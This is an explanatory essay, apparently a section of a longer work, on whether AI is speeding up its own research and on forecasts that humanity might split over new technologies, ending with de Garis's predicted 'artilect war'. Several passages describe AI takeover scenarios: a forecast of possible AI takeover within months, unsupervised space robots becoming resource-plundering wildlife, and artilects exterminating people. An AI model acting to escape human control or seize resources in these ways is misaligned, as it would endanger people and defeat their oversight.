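A median of 1.2 is too close to the threshold to settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues instead assume that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes the return exactly 1. They also list other estimates of software progress, from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, which imply returns from about 0.4 to 2.1 if research effort tripled each year.

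Eth and Davidson measure research effort by the number of researchers, while Cunningham and colleagues also count the computing power used for experiments, because the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If much of the progress came from running more experiments, crediting all of it to researchers will overstate what additional researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

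Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that recent improvements in training methods have helped large models much more than small ones, about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If new methods show their full advantage only on bigger machines, artificial researchers with a fixed number of chips will eventually run out of improvements they can use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less pessimistic explanation, which is that companies may have looked mainly for methods that suit bigger machines because they expected to have bigger machines every year.

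### Experiments, chips and physical work

A research project can move only as fast as its slowest necessary step allows. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and the remaining tenth took as long as before, the project would be only ten times faster, however intelligent the AI became.

Experiments are the step most likely to slow AI research. Epoch AI estimated that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. A million artificial researchers on the same chips would have a million times more ideas to test but no more computing power to test them with. They might choose their experiments more wisely, but nobody knows to what extent better thinking can replace more experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing,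 but their results were inconclusive.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also let experiments and training runs use less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. This argument holds if small experiments reliably predict what happens in large models, but Gundlach's results suggest that they often do not.

Uneven progress can also stop an acceleration that has begun. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, training would still need half as much as before, so its efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect spurts in areas where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster.

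Software research avoids the delay of building factories and power stations. Companies can also use the revenue from better AI to buy more chips, which creates a second feedback loop, but that loop depends on physical construction. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that AI can become good at solving problems in general only through slow and expensive contact with the real world. This argument is most convincing for fields such as medicine, where a trial may have to follow patients for years, and less convincing for AI research itself, where the experiments run on computers.

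### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus, whose price series for computing goes back to calculation by hand, applied similar reasoning to the whole economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he argued that whether the economy is approaching a singularity depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs.

Suppose, for example, that computing accounts for 5 percent of a firm's costs and becomes a hundred times cheaper. If computing easily replaces labour and materials (an elasticity of substitution of 2), the firm buys so much more of it that its share of costs rises to 84 percent. Further improvements in computing then speed up almost everything the firm does. If substitution is difficult (an elasticity of 0.5), the share falls to about 0.5 percent, and the firm's growth depends on everything else.

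Nordhaus reasoned that if a singularity were approaching, productivity growth should accelerate, a rising share of income should go to owners of capital instead of workers, and information technology should make up a growing share of capital. He found no acceleration in productivity. The two shares had risen, but so slowly that extending the trends put a singularity about a century away. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

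His data predate today's AI systems, and the trends could change quickly if AI became a good substitute for most kinds of work. There was little sign of this in early 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

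Tests of this kind would give little warning of an intelligence explosion inside AI companies, because AI could become much better at AI research before it changed much else. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and consider it more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research is done by its model Claude. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from 1 percent in March, and collaborated on more than 90 percent. None of the work was fully autonomous. About 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

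According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's Claude is building its own next version, company says* (2026), Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while people supervise, and "collaborates" if it does large parts of the work under close human direction. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, so some caution about the exact figures is warranted.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast research advances. If Claude had done its 26 percent instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, research would have been only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also speeds up much of the other work, but the index does not measure that speedup.

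Anthropic said in its Risk Report of August 2026 that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the company's new code and that AI made research significantly faster, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). But Anthropic did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

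By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The ratio had been below 1 before June. The typical researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still chose which ideas to pursue.

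OpenAI warns that overall progress probably will not keep pace with these figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown considerably.

Good results on well-defined tasks do not yet show that AI can make discoveries. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI system can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measurements, gave six AI models the harder task of improving the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

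Contestants had already made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each further 1 percent gain took people about 16 hours of work. The AI models started from the highly optimised 78th record and could spend up to $10,000. According to The Decoder, AI agents had made only small contributions so far.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to robots that help people pick apples but mostly take the low-hanging fruit. The agents contribute on their own, but mostly by finding easy improvements. If the comparison is right, each new model brings a burst of these improvements and then runs out of them. Progress would keep accelerating only if new models could reach harder improvements faster than the easier ones ran out.

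### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration. They use Epoch's Capabilities Index and reason roughly as follows:

1. To raise the index by one point through better software alone, efficiency has to rise by about 15 percent.
2. With a return to research of 1, software that is 15 percent more efficient needs 15 percent more research effort to keep improving at the same rate.
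3. Each additional point must therefore make AI useful enough to raise research effort by at least 15 percent. If it adds less, progress slows down unless people add more researchers or computing power.

They then estimate the actual gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, which is well short of 15 percent.

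The real gap is probably wider, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold estimate very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. Spread over the same 16 points, these gains come to 2 to 4 percent per point, so the feedback would have to be about four to seven times stronger to sustain itself. The futurist Ramez Naam calculates a similar figure, roughly five to ten times, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*.

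By the same calculation, more than half of the progress would stop if companies stopped using more computing power for each new model. If software efficiency triples and training compute grows 4.2-fold each year, efficiency adds about 7 points to the index and compute adds about 9.

These figures are averages over a period in which AI tools improved greatly, so they may understate how strong the feedback is now. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a July note on the METR (2026) paper, two of its authors write that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

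Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises the rest of the debate. Naam argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research and that further gains require exponentially more money and computing power. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They infer that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

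The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI systems went from unreliable addition in 2023 to what he describes as the solution of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In both fields, he argues, a system can make progress by persistently trying a huge number of ideas. The comparison is imperfect because testing an idea about training large models can take weeks and a great many chips, whereas a computer can check a formal proof quickly and with little computing power.

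### METR's study of Anthropic

Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign yet of speeding up. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the clearest sign would be an upward bend in benchmark results. Epoch's public index had risen at a fairly steady rate for two years. Earlier in 2026, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

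In November, METR published a study that challenged this view, after Anthropic gave METR's staff extensive access to internal data. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, quotes METR's conclusion that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Noahpinion quotes METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in late 2025. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

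This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research. It does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not doubled its pace. If progress doubled and AI caused four fifths of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would have made research about 1.7 times as fast.

Days before the study came out, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned public share sale to say that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic has a legal duty to warn investors about risks, but it also has a commercial reason to appear far ahead of its rivals.

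Critics found the study hard to assess. According to Hyperdimensional, researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out that Anthropic had removed much of the data from the public version, and that its spending on computing was growing faster than its models' capabilities. METR also relied on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index, which outsiders cannot check. The point about spending is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, because a company can buy more chips for experiments and agents without making its training runs grow faster.

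Even if METR is right, a doubled pace does not yet show that the acceleration sustains itself. Anthropic's computing power and staff also changed, and a temporary speedup from easy improvements would look the same at first. The test is whether the pace doubles again without correspondingly larger budgets.

Some forecasters expect technological progress to speed itself up. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress after METR's study, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. Mowshowitz thinks it is realistic, but less likely than not, that an AI will surpass people at AI research in 2027. He adds that people who changed their forecasts because of METR's study should have done so months earlier, since the companies had already described what was happening.

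More than 20 researchers had warned of this possibility in September, in the paper "What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?" They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. According to Srugim's *'מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים'* ("Millions of digital researchers"), they argue that AI that is expert at AI research could give one organisation the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. They expect that within the next few years, AI will fully automate research projects that now take people months.

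The authors want governments to require regular reports from AI companies, place independent auditors inside them, and limit how much the most advanced systems may improve in a given period. They warn that it may be too late to act once an intelligence explosion begins. A workforce of millions would make research faster at first, but would not by itself cause such an explosion. Whether research kept accelerating would depend on p + q and on the supply of chips for experiments.

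Companies or governments could also interrupt the loop deliberately. OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that partial restrictions may not slow it much. When the company restricted work on its most advanced model, Astra, in August, computing power for certain training experiments on that class of model fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the decline.

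### Claims that the singularity has begun

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made this claim in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" and calling the use of AI tools in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". The claim is true if any help AI gives to AI research counts as a takeoff, but not in Vinge's sense, in which nobody can see past the horizon. Altman himself went on to forecast what would follow, including systems with novel insights in 2026 and capable robots in 2027.

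Elon Musk posted "We have entered the Singularity" on X in January 2026. In its survey of definitions, METR lists him among those who apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to any feedback from AI to its own development. By that standard, the process started decades ago with computer-aided chip design. If Musk meant that progress had begun to sustain its own acceleration, later estimates by Cunningham and colleagues and by Naam do not support him.

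Jack Clark and his Anthropic colleague Marina Favaro define the term more strictly, reserving it for AI that has fully automated its own improvement. By that definition, it had not begun by August 2026, because Anthropic reported no fully autonomous research. In May, Clark estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity. This is the most cautious of the four statements and the hardest to prove wrong. It fits both Kurzweil's idea of a gradual change that ends in 2045 and a feedback loop that is strengthening but still too weak to sustain itself. Someone who expects progress to level off would deny that it is leading to a singularity, and present data cannot refute that.

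Another post on Noahpinion claims that superintelligence is "certainly here" and that we have entered the intelligence explosion, although not much in the world has changed. AI systems do exceed people at many mental tasks, so the first claim is defensible under a loose version of Vinge's definition, greater-than-human intelligence. But a world that has changed little does not fit Vinge's expectation that such intelligence would end the human era, or Ulam's description of a point after which human affairs could not continue as before.

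## Ways in which humanity might divide over a technology

A singularity could arrive without dividing humanity, so the second forecast needs separate arguments. That forecast is of a civilisational split, a lasting division of humanity into groups that live with different technologies and under different institutions, such as schools, courts and markets. Ordinary inequality does not meet this definition because, for example, a family without a car lives under the same laws as its neighbours, shops in the same places and can buy a car later.

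Writers on the subject describe four kinds of split:

- *By conviction.* People disagree about whether a technology should exist at all.
- *By choice.* Anyone can have the technology, but some people refuse it.
- *By access.* Some people want the technology but cannot afford or obtain it.
- *By biology or place.* People who have enhanced themselves become a separate population, or leave Earth.

A remedy for one kind of division can be useless against another. Making brain implants free would prevent a division between people who can afford them and people who can't, but it would not persuade those who refuse implants, and it would alarm anyone who wants to ban them.

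### Whether a technology should exist

A split by conviction arises when people think a technology will harm them even if they never use it. People who merely dislike brain implants can live next door to someone who has one, but they would find it harder to tolerate a neighbour building superhuman machines that they expect to exterminate humanity. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis forecasts a war over such machines between Cosmists, who want to build them, and Terrans, who oppose them. A third camp, the Cyborgs, want to become such machines themselves.

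Individuals cannot settle this kind of dispute by each going their own way, but governments might settle it through safety conditions that both sides can accept or through a ban. Vinge thought a ban would fail because every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it only ensures someone else gets it first.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, notes in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that the technologies people have really held back, such as nuclear power, tend to be matters of collective political decision. This counts against Vinge's argument that a ban only lets someone else get the technology first. But a country that gives up nuclear power can burn gas or build wind farms, whereas one that gave up superhuman machines might find no substitute, so Vinge's argument is stronger for them. His argument also assumes, though,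 that someone else is able to carry on. As long as the leading AI supercomputers cost billions of dollars, few organisations can, and an agreement among those few would do much to hold the technology back.

### Refusing what others use

Amodei's own concern is what he calls the "opt-out problem". He fears that some people will refuse the benefits of AI, as some now refuse vaccines. The people least able to make good decisions might reject the technologies that would improve their decisions. Their decisions would then get even worse relative to everyone else's, and they would go on rejecting new technologies until they formed a "dystopian underclass".

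This loop can occur only if the technology improves people's judgement and most of the people who refuse it have poor judgement. The second condition is doubtful. People may refuse AI for religious reasons, to protect their privacy, or to keep practising a skill, and none of these is a sign of poor judgement. If relying on AI turned out to weaken people's ability to think for themselves, refusing it would have been the better decision.

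Amodei does not think it is ethical to coerce people. He proposes improving their understanding of science, perhaps with help from AI, and he suspects the problem will fade. He writes that anti-technology movements have historically been "more bark than bite" because most people eventually adopt a technology when the decision is theirs alone. The argument is reasonable for consumer goods and medicines, but by his own account it does not apply to technologies that whole societies decide on together.

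Individuals cannot opt out of some technologies. For example, Amodei suggests fighting disease by releasing mosquitoes that carry a bacterium that stops them from spreading the disease. This would protect everyone in the area, including people who object. Such a programme could not split people into those who use the technology and those who refuse it, but it could still split them over whether it is right.

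What happens to people who refuse a technology also depends on what others do. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil coined the term "mostly original substrate humans" for people in the later twenty-first century who still think with their natural neurons and have no implants. He expected that by 2099 they would be unable to hold a meaningful conversation with people who had implants. They would be left out because everyone else had changed, even though nobody had taken anything away from them.

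Employers, shops and governments partly determine how hard it is to refuse AI. A person who refuses it can still pay taxes if the tax office keeps a counter with human staff, but refusing becomes much harder if the office closes that counter.

### Who can afford or obtain it

A split by access has more familiar causes, such as high prices, poor distribution and legal restrictions. Vinge gave an early warning about it in a 1993 paper. In the conference version, he credits an informal reviewer with pointing out that amplifying the intelligence of individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". In a second version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he gives the warning as his own opinion.

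His explanation is that evolution has taught people to treat competition as deadly. He adds that much of this deadliness may be unnecessary today, because losers copy the winners' tricks and join the winners' enterprises. Gaps between firms or countries often close this way. But the losers have to be able to copy the trick, and an expensive brain operation is harder to copy than a method of running a factory.

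Amodei is more optimistic about rich countries. He expects people to worry that longer lives and cognitive enhancement will be "only for the rich", but argues that they might not be, because markets usually make valuable technologies cheaper over time and democratic governments can pay for universal access when voters demand it.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who describes a small elite of upgraded humans in *Homo Deus* (2016), gives a reason to doubt the second point. Twentieth-century states provided medicine for the masses partly because they needed healthy soldiers and workers. If machines replace both, elites lose that motive. Amodei relies on citizens to demand enhancement, but such demands would have little effect in the future Harari imagines. The outcome depends on whether ordinary people keep their political power after they lose their economic importance. Universal pensions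 are some evidence that they could, since retired people vote and states support them without needing their labour.

Even Amodei expects poor countries to lag behind rich ones for a long time. He puts income per person at about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. His "dream scenario" for developing economies is growth of 20 percent a year. Even if the population did not grow, ten years of that would raise income per person from $2,000 to about $12,400, only a sixth of the present American figure. AI companies, aid donors and governments could narrow the gap faster by sharing the technology, but he writes that those who are behind will not fully catch up in the first few years.

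### Separate populations and separate worlds

Enhancement means raising a person's abilities above the normal human range, so glasses do not count. Unequal access to enhancement could lead to biological differences if parents can buy it for their children and the children pass it on.

The molecular biologist Lee Silver, whose 1997 book *Remaking Eden* is described in Reason's *Liberation Biology*, forecast that genetic enrichment could divide humanity. According to Beliefnet's *The Dawn of a Second Human Species* (2000), Silver expects enrichment to remain expensive for the foreseeable future. People who can afford it for their children would become the GenRich, and everyone else would remain Naturals. After a few centuries, the division between rich and poor might become hereditary, and humanity might split into two species.

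Silver's assumption about cost is plausible. In the United States, one cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) still typically costs more than $10,000, over four decades after the first IVF birth. But Israel's public health system pays for the treatment, so a government can make a technology affordable without waiting for its price to fall.

Genetic enhancement may not be able to split humanity into two species. Beliefnet cautioned in 2000 that nobody knew whether superior genes existed or how to identify them. Geneticists have since found that traits such as intelligence depend on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, so changing a few genes would do little. The GenRich and the Naturals would also have to stop having children with each other almost entirely. A child with one parent from each group would inherit about half of the GenRich parent's purchased genes, and enough such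 families would blur the boundary within a few generations.

Governments could prevent this split by regulating enrichment or paying for it, but they would have to act early. Children cannot consent to changes their parents make before birth or choose which group they are born into.

In *When Paths Diverge* (2015), Xenopoulos describes a humanity divided by both biology and place. He starts with the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that returns on capital have usually exceeded economic growth, which concentrates wealth. He then adds Kurzweil's singularity and arrives at a "posthuman elite" that uses up Earth's resources, transcends its own biology and leaves the poor on a dying planet. Piketty's data support the claim that wealth concentrates, but they do not show that the wealthy could keep a medical technology to themselves for generations, which the rest of the forecast requires.

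Moravec also expected a separation between Earth and space, for a different reason. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, he argues that biological humans are poorly suited to space and that machines will own it. *The Futurist* (1999) describes robot corporations that compete for market share, mine asteroids, and repair, reproduce and redesign themselves. People could join them. According to the synopsis of Moravec's *Robot* (1999), many of our descendants will seek immortality by uploading themselves into computers and becoming "ex humans". In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Blair calls them "Exes" and says they would live in space in strange bodies, such as giant robotic bushes.

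Biological humans would stay on Earth, in what Elon University's record of Moravec's predictions calls a "retirement community". This comfortable arrangement could fail if, as Moravec imagines, a company went bankrupt and left its research division in space unsupervised. The abandoned robots would become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" and eventually plunder all the local materials to make more machines. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, similarly describes the peace that Moravec expected as temporary, lasting while the AIs in space developed their skills. Distance would therefore postpone a conflict over resources without removing its cause. To prevent the conflict, people on Earth would have to keep control of distant machines more intelligent than they are.

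Moravec's scenario, in which machines leave and people stay, divides humanity only if those machines, the Exes, still count as human. He seems content to leave that question open. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he writes that, depending on one's point of view, humanity will have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new.

Vinge wrote that even if everything went as well as possible, the goal for people who remained unaltered would be "benign treatment", perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". In that case, their safety would depend on the kindness of their superiors, who might let them seem to be in charge as a courtesy.

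Vinge found little to guarantee that superior minds would be kind to inferior ones. He recalled a rule that he attributed to Good, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors", but admitted that he could not easily say what anyone would gain by following it. A mind that expects more intelligent successors may want to establish a custom of kindness to inferiors before it becomes one itself, but this helps only if the successors care how it behaved.

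### What experts told Elon University in 2026

For a 2026 report on human resilience, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked technology experts how individuals and societies might "embrace, resist and/or struggle with" a much larger role for AI, which abilities people would need, and what they should do now. Hundreds of experts answered, according to *The Great Divide*, a chapter of the report. The report includes more than 200 of their essays, and this chapter contains 18 that deal mainly with differences and inequality.

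Avi Bar-Zeev wrote the essay that comes closest to a forecast of a split. He has worked for thirty years on spatial computing, which places computer-generated images in a person's physical surroundings, and he is president of the company Reality Prime. Bar-Zeev (2026) expects people to form three groups:

- Enthusiasts will build their lives around AI, with external memories, digital copies of themselves, and AI systems that make decisions for them.
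- Pragmatic late adopters will use AI once it has proved its value to others, or when they cannot avoid it.
- Rejecters will do without AI completely. They may find themselves shut out of things as simple as shopping, and may come to look at modern civilisation "much as the Amish do". The editors' headline turns this into "the modern Amish".

Bar-Zeev hopes the pragmatists will be the largest group. If either of the other groups outgrew them, he thinks serious conflict could follow, and eventually a "permanent caste-like split". He expects the proportions to differ between countries and cultures. He also points out that the rejecters would cope best if the technology failed, an advantage of refusal that Amodei does not mention.

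Several other contributors expect humanity to divide even if nobody refuses AI. Fabio Morandín-Ahuerma, who studies the philosophy of AI in Mexico, thinks a minority will use AI to reason better, another minority will resist it or lack access, and the majority will become passively dependent on systems they do not understand. He sees the main danger among the adopters, which is almost the reverse of Amodei's opt-out problem. The internet engineer Russ White predicts a division between those who own AI systems and those who use them. Megan Peters stresses that low- and middle-income countries bear a disproportionate share of AI's burdens but have no say in the decisions.

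The canvass is useful as a collection of possibilities, but it cannot show how likely each one is or how many experts believe in it. Elon University collected essays from experts willing to write them, whereas a representative survey would put the same questions, with countable answers, to a random sample of a defined population. In its question, the university also told the experts to expect a much larger role for AI and mentioned embracing and resisting it, which may have encouraged them to sort people into camps. The editors grouped these 18 essays because of their subject, so their number doesn't show how common the worry is.

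Dividing people into two or three groups also assumes that they accept or reject AI as a whole. In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) imagine a future in which people, machines and organisations assemble their outlooks from interchangeable parts. Someone might accept artificial organs but refuse AI advice, and have different allies on each question, so society would not split into fixed camps. Veitas and Weinbaum expect this to happen when resources are abundant enough that nobody has to compete for them. If people did have to compete, and a few technologies gave their users a decisive advantage, people would be much less free to choose which technologies to accept.

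### Telling a split from a delay

New technologies always reach some people before others, so every split looks like a delay at first. Four tests help to tell them apart:

1. *The division persists across generations.* Children grow up on their parents' side and mostly stay there.
2. *People cannot easily cross over.* Changing sides takes years, costs a great deal, or is physically impossible.
3. *Each side has its own institutions.* These might be schools, laws, markets or marriage customs.
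4. *The gap widens.* The later group is not catching up, even slowly.

The result of the fourth test depends on how the technology grows. Suppose one group always receives a technology ten years after another. If performance doubles every two years, the leaders' version always performs 32 times as well. If the doubling time falls to one year and stays there, the same delay eventually makes the leaders' version 1,024 times as good. If performance levels off, the later group catches up.

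Accelerating progress could therefore turn a harmless delay into a widening gap, even if nobody refused anything and the delay never grew longer. This is the most direct connection between the two singularity forecasts. But the gap matters only if the extra performance changes people's lives, and a phone that is 32 times as powerful does not make its owner 32 times as well off.

| Test | Mobile phones | Vaccination refusal | Old Order Amish |
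|---|---|---|---|
| Persists across generations | No | Mostly as a movement, less often within families | Yes |
| Hard to cross over | No | No | Yes, though leaving is legal |
| Separate institutions | No | Few | Yes |
| Gap widens | No, for basic phones | Not because of the refusal itself | In technology, but not clearly in welfare |

**Mobile phones** reached poorer people after a delay. Only the rich had them at first, but Amodei points out that they spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa by ordinary trade, without charity. A early forecast of a lasting divide would therefore have been wrong. People could join the phone owners by buying a handset, and phone owners did not need separate schools or courts. Smartphones and fast connections are still unequally distributed, which shows how a population can catch up with one version of a technology while it waits for the next.

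**Vaccination refusal** has lasted much longer. Britain made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in 1853, and an organised opposition soon followed. But the movement has mostly persisted by finding new supporters. Adults whose parents refused can usually get vaccinated in a few appointments, although too late to prevent childhood illness. Refusers and everyone else mostly use the same hospitals and live under the same laws. The exceptions are close-knit religious communities, such as some orthodox Protestants in the Netherlands, who pass on their refusal along with their churches and schools.

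Vaccines also lack the feedback that Amodei fears, because being vaccinated against measles does not make anyone better at deciding whether to have the next vaccine. The comparison supports his claim that some people will refuse a beneficial technology, but not his fear of an ever-widening gap, which would require a technology that improves judgement.

The Old Order Amish, Christian communities in North America that restrict their use of modern technology, come closest to a split. They have lived apart for more than a century, and most of their children join the church as adults. They have their own congregations, their own German dialect and mostly their own schools. Members can leave at any time, but they do so with only eight years of schooling, and relatives and friends may shun those who were baptised. Outsiders rarely join.

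The widening gap is harder to judge. The world around the Amish has changed faster than they have, so the difference in technology has grown. But they were never cut off from the rest of the economy. They sell to outsiders, use hospitals and depend on the same state for protection, and their restrictions have not turned them into an underclass. They also accept some new technologies, which their congregations decide on together.

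The Amish are a poor model for Bar-Zeev's rejecters. Their church and language, which are older than the technologies they decline, keep them separate. So do their schools, most of which they founded in the twentieth century, when small rural public schools were being merged into larger ones. People who individually decide to live without AI have none of these, and their children would have little reason to keep living without it.

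## De Garis's forecast of a war over building superhuman machines

Hugo de Garis predicts a war over whether to build superhuman machines. He spent much of his career trying to build them, working in Japan, Belgium, the United States and China on "artificial brains", large networks of simulated neurons that he hoped would control robots. He calls a machine of godlike intelligence an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect". Since 1989 he has warned that disagreement over whether to build artilects could dominate politics in the twenty-first century.

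In his book manuscript *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) considers it almost certain that this dispute will end in a war in the second half of the century. He expects the war to kill billions of people, which he calls "gigadeath". He outlined how it would begin in a short 2008 paper with the same title.

De Garis sympathizes with both sides. He is privately a Cosmist, someone who wants to build artilects, and he thinks it would be a cosmic tragedy if nobody ever did. But he sides publicly with the Terrans, who oppose artilects, because he wants people to have the chance to stop researchers like him.

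### What the three camps want

**The Cosmists** argue that human concerns are tiny in a universe with a trillion trillion stars, and that an immortal machine could explore and understand that universe as people never will. De Garis thinks this vision will appeal to many people as a religion compatible with science.

De Garis asks readers to imagine an alien who visited Earth three billion years ago and altered all its bacteria so they could never evolve into larger creatures. This would have spared the bacteria, but there would have been no Einstein or Beethoven. The comparison is weak because people, unlike bacteria, have hopes and plans to lose.

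De Garis also gives two reasons why Cosmists may prevail even if few people find their vision attractive. By the time artilects look dangerous, intelligent machines will be the world's largest industry, and millions of jobs will depend on them. The United States and China will also keep developing robot soldiers, because each will fear that the other is ahead.

**The Terrans** fear that artilects might come to see people as pests and exterminate them as casually as people swat mosquitoes. De Garis expects engineers to evolve artilects instead of designing them. They would generate many variants, keep the best performers, alter them slightly and repeat. This can produce a machine that works without anyone understanding how, so nobody could rule out the danger in advance. The Terrans conclude that the only way to eliminate the risk is never to build an artilect.

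This argument remains relevant, although AI developers now mostly train neural networks with calculated corrections rather than random mutations. They still cannot reliably predict a large network's behaviour from its structure.

**The Cyborgs** want to become artilects by adding components to their brains. Some hope this will prevent the conflict, because nobody would need to fear artilects if everyone became one. De Garis calls this naive because people would change at different rates, and the Terrans would regard a Cyborg as an artilect disguised as a human.

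### Why each side might attack first

The forecast depends on six premises:

1. Computer hardware will allow machines vastly more capable than the human brain.
2. People will disagree about whether to build them.
3. The disagreement will override other loyalties, such as nationality.
4. The Terrans will have to act before the machines exist.
5. The Cosmists will foresee this and arm themselves.
6. Late-century weapons will make the war kill billions of people.

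The Terrans and Cosmists might both prefer peace, but each side has a reason to attack first. An artilect could easily defeat the Terrans, so they can win only if they attack before anyone has built one. The Cosmists can foresee this, which gives them reason to hide their research, finish it quickly and build weapons. When the Terrans discover or suspect these preparations, they conclude that they have even less time.

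In the 2008 version, de Garis expects the violence to start with assassinations of company heads and arson at robot factories. The Terrans then take over a world government and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million, but the Cosmists have armed themselves and strike back.

In the 2001 version, by contrast, de Garis expects accidents, such as a household robot poisoning its owners, to turn the public against intelligent machines. The United Nations tries to ban machines above a certain level of intelligence, and eventually almost every country agrees. The remaining Cosmists go into hiding. He imagines a few hundred of them building artilects and weapons on an asteroid while posing as a mining company or a religious order.

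This second story is more like a police hunt for a small group than a war between two halves of humanity. Billions of people could die only if those few hundred Cosmists developed weapons to match the combined forces of Earth's governments.

### The hardware figures

De Garis estimates the brain's computing power by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections each and 10 signals a second, which gives 10^16. Merkle reached the same figure in 1989. For the artilect, de Garis extends Moore's law until a single atom stores one bit, which he expected by about 2020. An apple-sized object contains roughly 10^24 atoms. If each atom switches in 10^-15 seconds, the object performs 10^39 switches a second. The 2008 paper rounds this up to 10^40, which is 10^24 times his figure for the brain.

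De Garis was wrong to forecast that memory would reach one bit per atom by 2020. The largest fingernail-sized memory cards on sale that year held a terabyte and used several hundred million atoms for each bit. Physicists at IBM had stored a bit on a single atom in 2017, but only in a laboratory apparatus cooled almost to absolute zero. If memory density doubled every two years from 2020, it would reach one bit per atom around 2080, so the error alone does not rule out a war late in the century.

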